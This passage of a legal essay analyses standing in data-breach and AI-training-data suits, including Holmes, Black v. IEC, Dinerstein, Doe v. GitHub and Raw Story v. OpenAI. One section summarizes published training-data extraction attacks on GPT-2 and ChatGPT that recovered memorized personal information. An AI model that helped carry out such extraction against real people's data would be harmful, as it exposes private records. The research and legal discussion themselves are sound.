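All four plaintiffs had also relied on the risk of future misuse. Richardson first addressed the old uncertainty over *Clapper*'s two wordings, noting that the Supreme Court had recently treated "certainly impending" and "substantial risk" as one standard and preferred the second phrase. But the Fourth Circuit sets a high bar for "substantial." In *Beck*, it had rejected a 33 percent chance of identity theft as too low, so Richardson concluded that the plaintiffs needed to show a probability of at least 33 percent, and presumably much more.

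Bias and Shaw feared that the hackers would post their numbers as well. Richardson found them in the same position as the 6,332 in *TransUnion*, who had also been unable to show that disclosure was coming just because it had happened to others. For Holmes and Cardenas, he listed what would still have to happen before anyone could impersonate them:

1. A criminal would have to obtain their particular numbers from the dark web.
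2. He would have to find enough other information about them to build a usable profile.
3. He would have to do both before the numbers changed, as they can when a driver moves to another state or renews a license.

The complaint gave no reason to think that the combined probability was above a third. Richardson criticized other appeals courts for skipping this exercise and, in his view, accepting the "reasonable probability" standard that Breyer had favored in his *Clapper* dissent. He acknowledged that the plaintiffs might have won on this point elsewhere. *Holmes* makes it hard to maintain the Second Circuit's view in *McMorris* that the circuits differ only on the facts.

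The list is a useful discipline, but the threshold repeats an error from *Beck*, where the court confused the share of breaches that lead to identity theft with the risk to any one person. The court once thought this number insufficient and now treats it as a minimum, which probably very few breach victims could meet. Richardson seemed uneasy about the threshold. He wrote that the panel was bound by *Beck*, and raised the possibility that a more serious harm might need a lower probability.

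Without an imminent harm, Bias and Shaw could not base standing on the time they had spent or the distress they felt. Richardson extended *Clapper*'s rule about self-inflicted costs to cover time as well as money, and reasoned that anyone can allege distress with little fear of being disproved. None of the four could seek an injunction to improve Elephant's security, because they had not shown that hackers were likely to hack Elephant again and take their data.

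### Black v. IEC Group (2026)

A year later the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, found standing in a case where no data had been posted publicly. In August 2023 IEC Group, a health plan administrator that does business as AmeriBen, told Melissa and Miles Black that an employee had emailed a spreadsheet containing their information to "one or more" plan members. The spreadsheet listed names, health care providers, claim numbers, dates of service and amounts billed or paid. Bloomberg Law's *IEC Group Defeats Consumer Class Action Over 2022 Data Breach* (2025) reports that the suit concerned more than 74,000 people and that the trial judge dismissed it in August 2025.

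The appeals court reversed on October 9, 2026. Judge Eric Tung chose a different analogue, breach of confidence, in which someone who learns private information in a confidential relationship discloses it without permission. Maatman, Davis and Capriotti recount in *Click To Arbitrate* that he traced the idea through cases back to England in 1614 and concluded that "a trust betrayed is the harm". The Blacks alleged that IEC had promised confidentiality in its privacy policy, so he also compared their injury with a breach of contract.

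Tung found further support in HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Patients cannot sue under it, but it makes some knowing disclosures a crime. Santiago (2026), in *AmeriBen's emailed spreadsheet sparks Ninth Circuit health data ruling*, points out that even a provider's name can be revealing if the provider is a psychiatrist or a fertility clinic.

The facts resemble those of *McMorris*, the earlier case of a misdirected spreadsheet. But the Blacks did not need to show that anyone wanted to misuse their data. Under Tung's reasoning, their injury was complete when the email reached someone who should not have had it, and one such recipient could be enough.

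Elbert, Rozen and Kiefer (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Holds Disclosure of Health Information Can Establish Standing in Data*, list several questions the Ninth Circuit left open. The court did not decide whether publicizing private facts would also support standing, or whether an intruder's access is enough without evidence that he viewed or took anything. It is also unclear how the ruling applies to less sensitive information, or to a company that made no promise of confidentiality. Other circuits have doubted parts of the reasoning.

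Hacking may be the hardest case, because a hacked company has usually tried, however badly, to protect the data, whereas IEC's own employee sent the spreadsheet. If the harm is a betrayal of trust, the defendant's conduct is part of the harm, and Elephant's objection that it disclosed nothing is much stronger than it was in *Holmes*. Plaintiffs can answer that a company also betrays its customers' trust when it promises to protect their records and then neglects to do so, and *Black* does not settle which view is right.

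### Leaked AI training data: the Mercor breach

These rulings are relevant to the suits filed in California after a March 2026 breach at Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to help train AI models. Federal judges in California must follow *Black*, but how much it helps a plaintiff depends on what data the thieves took and how Mercor obtained it.

A business of this kind can hold both personal records about its workers and the training material they produce. A worker has an obvious interest in keeping her Social Security number or identity documents private. A set of chemistry questions she wrote for an AI company may be valuable, but it probably reveals little about her. If it leaks, the AI company that paid for it has more reason to complain than she does.

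A worker who gave Mercor personal records in return for a promise of confidentiality could compare herself with the Blacks. Mercor could answer that a hack is not a disclosure by the company, and that HIPAA's protection of health records does not extend to ordinary employment files. She would be in a stronger position if she could prove that thieves had copied her file, not just that they had access to it. If they had also posted it publicly, she could rely on the reasoning of *Holmes*, which the Ninth Circuit has neither adopted nor rejected.

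She could also argue from the risk of identity theft. The Ninth Circuit allowed Zappos's customers to sue on that basis after a hack, but that was before *TransUnion*, so a worker seeking damages would be wise to allege distress or spending too.

A class action would face a further test after the pleading stage. In *Healy v. Milliman* (January 2026), the Ninth Circuit held that when a certified class seeks damages, unnamed members as well as named plaintiffs need evidence of standing at summary judgment, according to Gibson Dunn's *Ninth Circuit Issues Significant Decision Holding That Absent Class Members Must Demonstrate* (2026). Lawyers for Mercor's workers would then need evidence of whose files the thieves took, and much of it would have to come from Mercor's records.

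## 2019 to 2026: personal data that AI models were trained on or memorized

### Hospital records at Google

*Dinerstein v. Google* concerned patient records that the University of Chicago and its hospital chose to give Google, rather than records that were stolen. Google was to use them to train software that would predict patients' medical needs. Their December 2016 agreement covered adult patients from January 2010 to June 2016. It called for the university to remove everything that directly identified a patient except the dates of medical events, and it barred Google from identifying anyone.

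Matt Dinerstein, who stayed in the hospital twice in June 2015, sued in 2019 for himself and other patients, arguing that Google could still identify him. He alleged that Google knew exactly when he was in the building because he had used a smartphone with Google apps during both stays, and that it could match those times to the dates in the records. He also suspected that the doctors' free-text notes contained identifying details that the university had missed.

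The Seventh Circuit held in 2023 that Dinerstein lacked standing. He did not allege that Google had identified him, and the court knew of no case in which a plaintiff had sued successfully over the publication of anonymized information. Under *TransUnion*, he could not seek damages based only on the risk that Google might identify him later. That risk was also too speculative for an injunction, because he did not allege that Google had tried or intended to identify him. The court distinguished *Remijas* because nothing suggested that Google wanted the records in order to find out whose they were.

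The distinction is sound on these facts, though the court relied heavily on Google's promise, which it thought "enough to rule out" an imminent threat. The promise would not stop a hacker who stole the records from Google, but Dinerstein had not alleged that danger. A patient with evidence that somebody had tried to match the records would have a much better case.

Dinerstein also argued that the university had profited from his records by receiving a license to use the software, and that it owed him a share of that profit. The court answered that a plaintiff must show a loss of his own, whatever the defendant gained. So in the Seventh Circuit, people cannot establish standing just by showing that an AI company made money from their data.

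Dinerstein's last argument was that breaking a promise of confidentiality is an injury in itself. The court held that a breach of contract without further harm is not enough for standing, and acknowledged that another circuit disagreed. The Ninth Circuit later used a comparison with breach of contract to support standing in *Black*. Dinerstein might therefore have done better in California, although the spreadsheet in *Black* had names on it.

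### Data scraped from the web

Most training data comes from scraping, the automated copying of material from websites. On June 28, 2023, sixteen people sued OpenAI and its investor Microsoft in federal court in California over the scraping behind ChatGPT. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) called the case the first significant US class action to claim that generative AI tools violate consumer privacy. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had taken the personal data of millions of people without their consent. They also argued that OpenAI's failure to filter this data well enough put people at risk of ChatGPT disclosing it to strangers.

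No court ruled on whether that risk gave them standing. The plaintiffs dropped the suit in September 2023 but reserved the right to file again, according to Bloomberg Law's *First OpenAI Web-Scraping Class Action Voluntarily Dismissed* (2023). Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed a later suit against the same companies in May 2024, as Brittain (2024) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now*. In a two-page order, he wrote that the 204-page complaint was so full of "unnecessary and distracting allegations" that he could hardly assess the claims, and he let the plaintiffs try again. Two weeks later, a California judge cited that ruling in provisionally dismissing a similar suit against Google, according to Konnath (2024) in *Google Gets Tweaked AI Data-Scraping Complaint Axed*.

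Scraped datasets contain sensitive records. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson, Agnew and colleagues audited DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images for training image models. They examined about 0.1 percent of it and found images of credit cards, passports, driver's licenses and birth certificates, as well as more than 800 job application documents, such as résumés, that they could tie to real people. They estimated that the whole collection contains hundreds of millions of images with personal information, including faces.

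A woman who found her own license in CommonPool would have stronger evidence than Dinerstein had, because the record would identify her and anyone could download the dataset. She could argue under *Holmes* that her number had become accessible to many people. The dataset's makers would answer that the number was already on the open web when they collected it. She would then have to show that they had made it easier to find, or had kept it available after the original page disappeared.

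### Memorization and extraction

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. The model does not keep its training documents in a file it can look up, but its weights sometimes encode a passage so closely that the model can reproduce it, which is called memorization. Extraction means getting the model to output such a passage. Passages that appear many times in the training data are more likely to be memorized, but some are memorized without being repeated.

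In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues showed that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, could reproduce personal data from its training set. They generated hundreds of thousands of texts with the model, picked 1,800 that seemed likely to contain memorized training data, and confirmed that 604 did. Of these, 46 contained people's names (not counting news stories) and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals.

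In 2023 Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that they had recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages from ChatGPT with about $200 of queries. About 17 percent of the outputs they tested contained memorized personal information. That rate comes from a deliberate attack on an old model, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would see someone's phone number.

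By contrast, Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that an automated detector found no personal information in the Gemma 3 models' memorized output. Google prompted the models with the openings of passages sampled from their training data and checked whether their continuations matched the originals. The result is good evidence that these models rarely memorize personal information. It doesn't rule out that they memorized some individual's record, because Google tested only a sample of the passages and used only one way of prompting.

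In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar, Jagielski, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that one person's exposure also depends on other people's data. In their experiments, adding some people's details increased memorization of others' details by as much as 7.5 times, and removing some details could cause the model to memorize different ones. A court order to delete one plaintiff's record and retrain the model might therefore expose someone else's.

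An AI company can argue that memorization harms nobody until the model outputs the data. This resembles Kavanaugh's point in *TransUnion* about the letter left in a desk drawer. The comparison works well for past harm but less well for future harm, since millions of strangers send prompts to a popular chatbot and any of them might cause it to output the data. It is harder to say whether that possibility is a substantial risk to a particular person. The most detailed rulings on this question concern computer code and news articles, so they apply to personal data only by analogy.

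### Doe v. GitHub

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts software projects. In 2021 it and OpenAI released Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers. Copilot was trained partly on code from GitHub's public projects, much of it under licenses that require anyone who copies the code to credit its author. Several programmers sued anonymously, alleging that Copilot reproduced such code without credit and exposed their personal data.

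In *Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2023), the plaintiffs alleged that Copilot contained their "sensitive personal data" but did not specify any. Judge Jon Tigar of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the privacy claims with permission to amend. Without knowing what the data was, he could not infer that its misuse would invade the plaintiffs' privacy. The amended complaint left out the claims under GitHub's privacy policy and California's consumer privacy law.

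The claims about code went further, because the plaintiffs could seek an injunction, though not damages. They had examples of Copilot reproducing other programmers' code but not their own, so they could not get damages for past copying, and *TransUnion* ruled out damages for the risk of future copying. Tigar allowed the request for an injunction because he found it plausible that Copilot would reproduce their code too. Its training data included all public GitHub projects, and the plaintiffs alleged that GitHub's own research had found it reproducing training code "about 1% of the time".

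GitHub and Microsoft objected that the plaintiffs had not described their code or how likely a user was to enter a prompt that would produce it. Judge Tigar thought this was too much to ask at the pleading stage, when only the defendants knew how the tools worked. He was more generous to plaintiffs than the court in *Reilly*, which counted it against the plaintiffs that they did not know what the hacker had done.

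The plaintiffs then tested Copilot. Given the first few lines of one programmer's code, Copilot completed it almost word for word. Three of the five plaintiffs, Does 1, 2 and 5, reported such results in an amended complaint. The defendants cited *Clapper* and argued that the plaintiffs had manufactured their injury. In the same court's *Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024), Judge Tigar disagreed and allowed the three to seek damages. He reasoned that *Clapper* was about people who spent money to avoid a speculative harm, whereas these plaintiffs alleged a harm that had already happened. He also reasoned that a person can have standing over an injury she knowingly brought on herself. He relied partly on a Supreme Court case about "testers", who pose as customers to find out whether a business discriminates.

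The defendants also argued that no real user would enter such prompts. "Maybe so", Tigar replied, but that affected the amount of damages, not standing. Does 3 and 4 had no outputs to show, so he permanently dismissed their request for damages, though they could still seek an injunction.

### Raw Story v. OpenAI

The news publishers Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI in February 2024, alleging that it had violated the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by removing authors' names, titles and copyright notices from thousands of their articles before training ChatGPT on them. They asked for damages for the removal and an injunction against future plagiarism.

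In November 2024, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in *Raw Story Media v. OpenAI* that the publishers lacked standing to seek either damages or an injunction. They had not alleged that ChatGPT had given anyone a copy of an article with the byline removed, and she found that removing a byline from a copy nobody sees did not resemble any traditional harm. She found no standing for an injunction because ChatGPT was trained on so much text that the chance of it plagiarizing one of their articles "seems remote".

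That last point is doubtful, because whether the model memorized the article in question matters more than the amount of other training data. McMahon also gave no weight to how many questions people ask ChatGPT, while the plaintiffs in *GitHub* had relied on the volume of use. Still, the publishers had only statistics about an earlier version of ChatGPT, and the *GitHub* plaintiffs had at least some examples of copied code and a figure from the company.

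Another judge in the same court, Jed Rakoff, allowed a similar suit by The Intercept, a news site, to proceed. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Intercept Media Inc. v. Open AI Inc* (2025), he found that removing copyright information caused the same kind of harm that courts had long recognized in copyright cases.

The Second Circuit revived *Raw Story* on December 4, 2026, by two votes to one. Faisal (2026), in *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*, reports that Judge Richard Wesley found a plausible injury in the way OpenAI had removed the names and notices, because the process involved copying the articles without authorization. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, reasoning that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if the names and notices had stayed on. The majority did not decide whether removing them is an injury in itself. It sent the case back with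 directions to let the publishers amend their complaint, according to Raw Story (2026).

Jacobs had a point, since a company that kept every byline would have copied just as much. But under the majority's reasoning, a plaintiff can be injured before a model outputs anything, at least if she owns what the company copied. That reasoning is little help to someone whose address or diagnosis is in the training data, because nobody holds copyright in facts about herself. She would need to show that the copying resembled a traditional invasion of privacy, and *Dinerstein* suggests that this is hard if the company never tried to find out who she was.

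### Thele v. Google

A July 2026 ruling did concern personal data, though not memorization. The plaintiffs in *Thele v. Google* complained that Google had turned on its Gemini AI features by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet. They alleged that Gemini "could have" learned about their finances, health and jobs. A federal judge in California held that this was not an injury because they had not identified any data that Gemini had accessed or used, according to Wen, a lawyer at a firm that defends companies in such suits. They also could not get an injunction, because they could turn the features off. The judge allowed them to amend their complaint, according to MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026).

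The first part of the ruling matches how Tigar treated the privacy claims in *GitHub*. The second part would not apply to memorized data, because a person has no setting she can use to remove her record from a model someone else trained.

### The chance that a model reveals one person's record

An illustrative calculation shows why McMahon and Tigar could both sound reasonable. Suppose that each response a chatbot gives has the same small chance *p* of revealing one woman's record, whatever happened in earlier responses. The chance that a single response does not reveal it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *N* responses does is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one does is therefore

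1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If *p*, the chance that a response discloses the data, is one in a billion, any given response is almost certainly harmless, but the chance of at least one disclosure over a billion responses is about 63 percent. That chance would pass the one-third threshold from *Beck* and *Holmes* after roughly 400 million responses.

But the result depends heavily on *p*. If *p* is one in ten billion, the chance of disclosure over a billion responses falls to about 10 percent, and if it is one in a hundred million, disclosure is practically certain. A plaintiff can rarely estimate *p*. Published rates usually describe how often a model reproduces anybody's data, as GitHub's 1 percent figure did. If 1 percent of responses each reproduced the record of one person out of ten million, *p* would average one in a billion, but it would be higher for people whose records appear on hundreds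 of pages than for those whose records appear on one. Treating the 1 percent as one person's risk would repeat the court's mistake with the 33 percent figure in *Beck*.

The risk also depends on the prompt. An ex-husband who types the woman's name and asks for her address is far more likely to get it than a user who wants a recipe. The company could test the model and search its logs to estimate her risk much better than she could, but she normally gets such evidence only after her complaint survives a motion to dismiss.

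### Memorized data under the breach tests

*McMorris*'s three factors mostly count against a plaintiff here. The first is whether someone deliberately targeted the data. A company that scrapes the web does target it in a sense, but to teach a model language rather than to impersonate anyone. The court in *Dinerstein* treated that difference in motive as decisive. If a criminal extracted records from a model, that would satisfy the factor, but extraction by researchers to expose a flaw probably would not.

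Misuse, the second factor, would be difficult to prove even if it happened. A fraudster could have taken a number from the web page that was scraped rather than from the chatbot, which would also make traceability hard to show. The third factor, sensitivity, depends on the record. A Social Security number is equally useful to a thief whether it comes from a model or a stolen database, but exposing a business email address that anyone can look up adds little risk.

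A plaintiff whose personal data an AI model memorized may be better off than a breach victim only when seeking an injunction, because a company that runs its own model can filter its outputs or stop offering it. The company loses that control if it publishes the model's weights for anyone to download.

The best evidence most people could get is an output they prompted themselves. Suppose the woman types part of her medical history into a chatbot and it correctly supplies the rest from a document in its training data. The 2024 *GitHub* ruling may not give her standing for damages, because the programmers in that case complained that Copilot copied their code without credit, a harm that did not depend on who saw the output. Disclosure causes harm when other people learn something private, and she already knew her own history. Showing it to her is not the publicity that *Holmes* requires, and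 even in *Black* the recipient was someone with no right to the information.

An output that only she has seen is therefore better understood as evidence than as a disclosure. It shows that the model has memorized her record and will output it in response to at least one prompt, which is more than the *Thele* plaintiffs or Does 3 and 4 could show. That could support an injunction if strangers are likely to enter similar prompts. For damages, she would probably need evidence that the chatbot had given her record to somebody else, or that finding the output had caused her a separate harm, such as distress, in a circuit that recognizes that harm.
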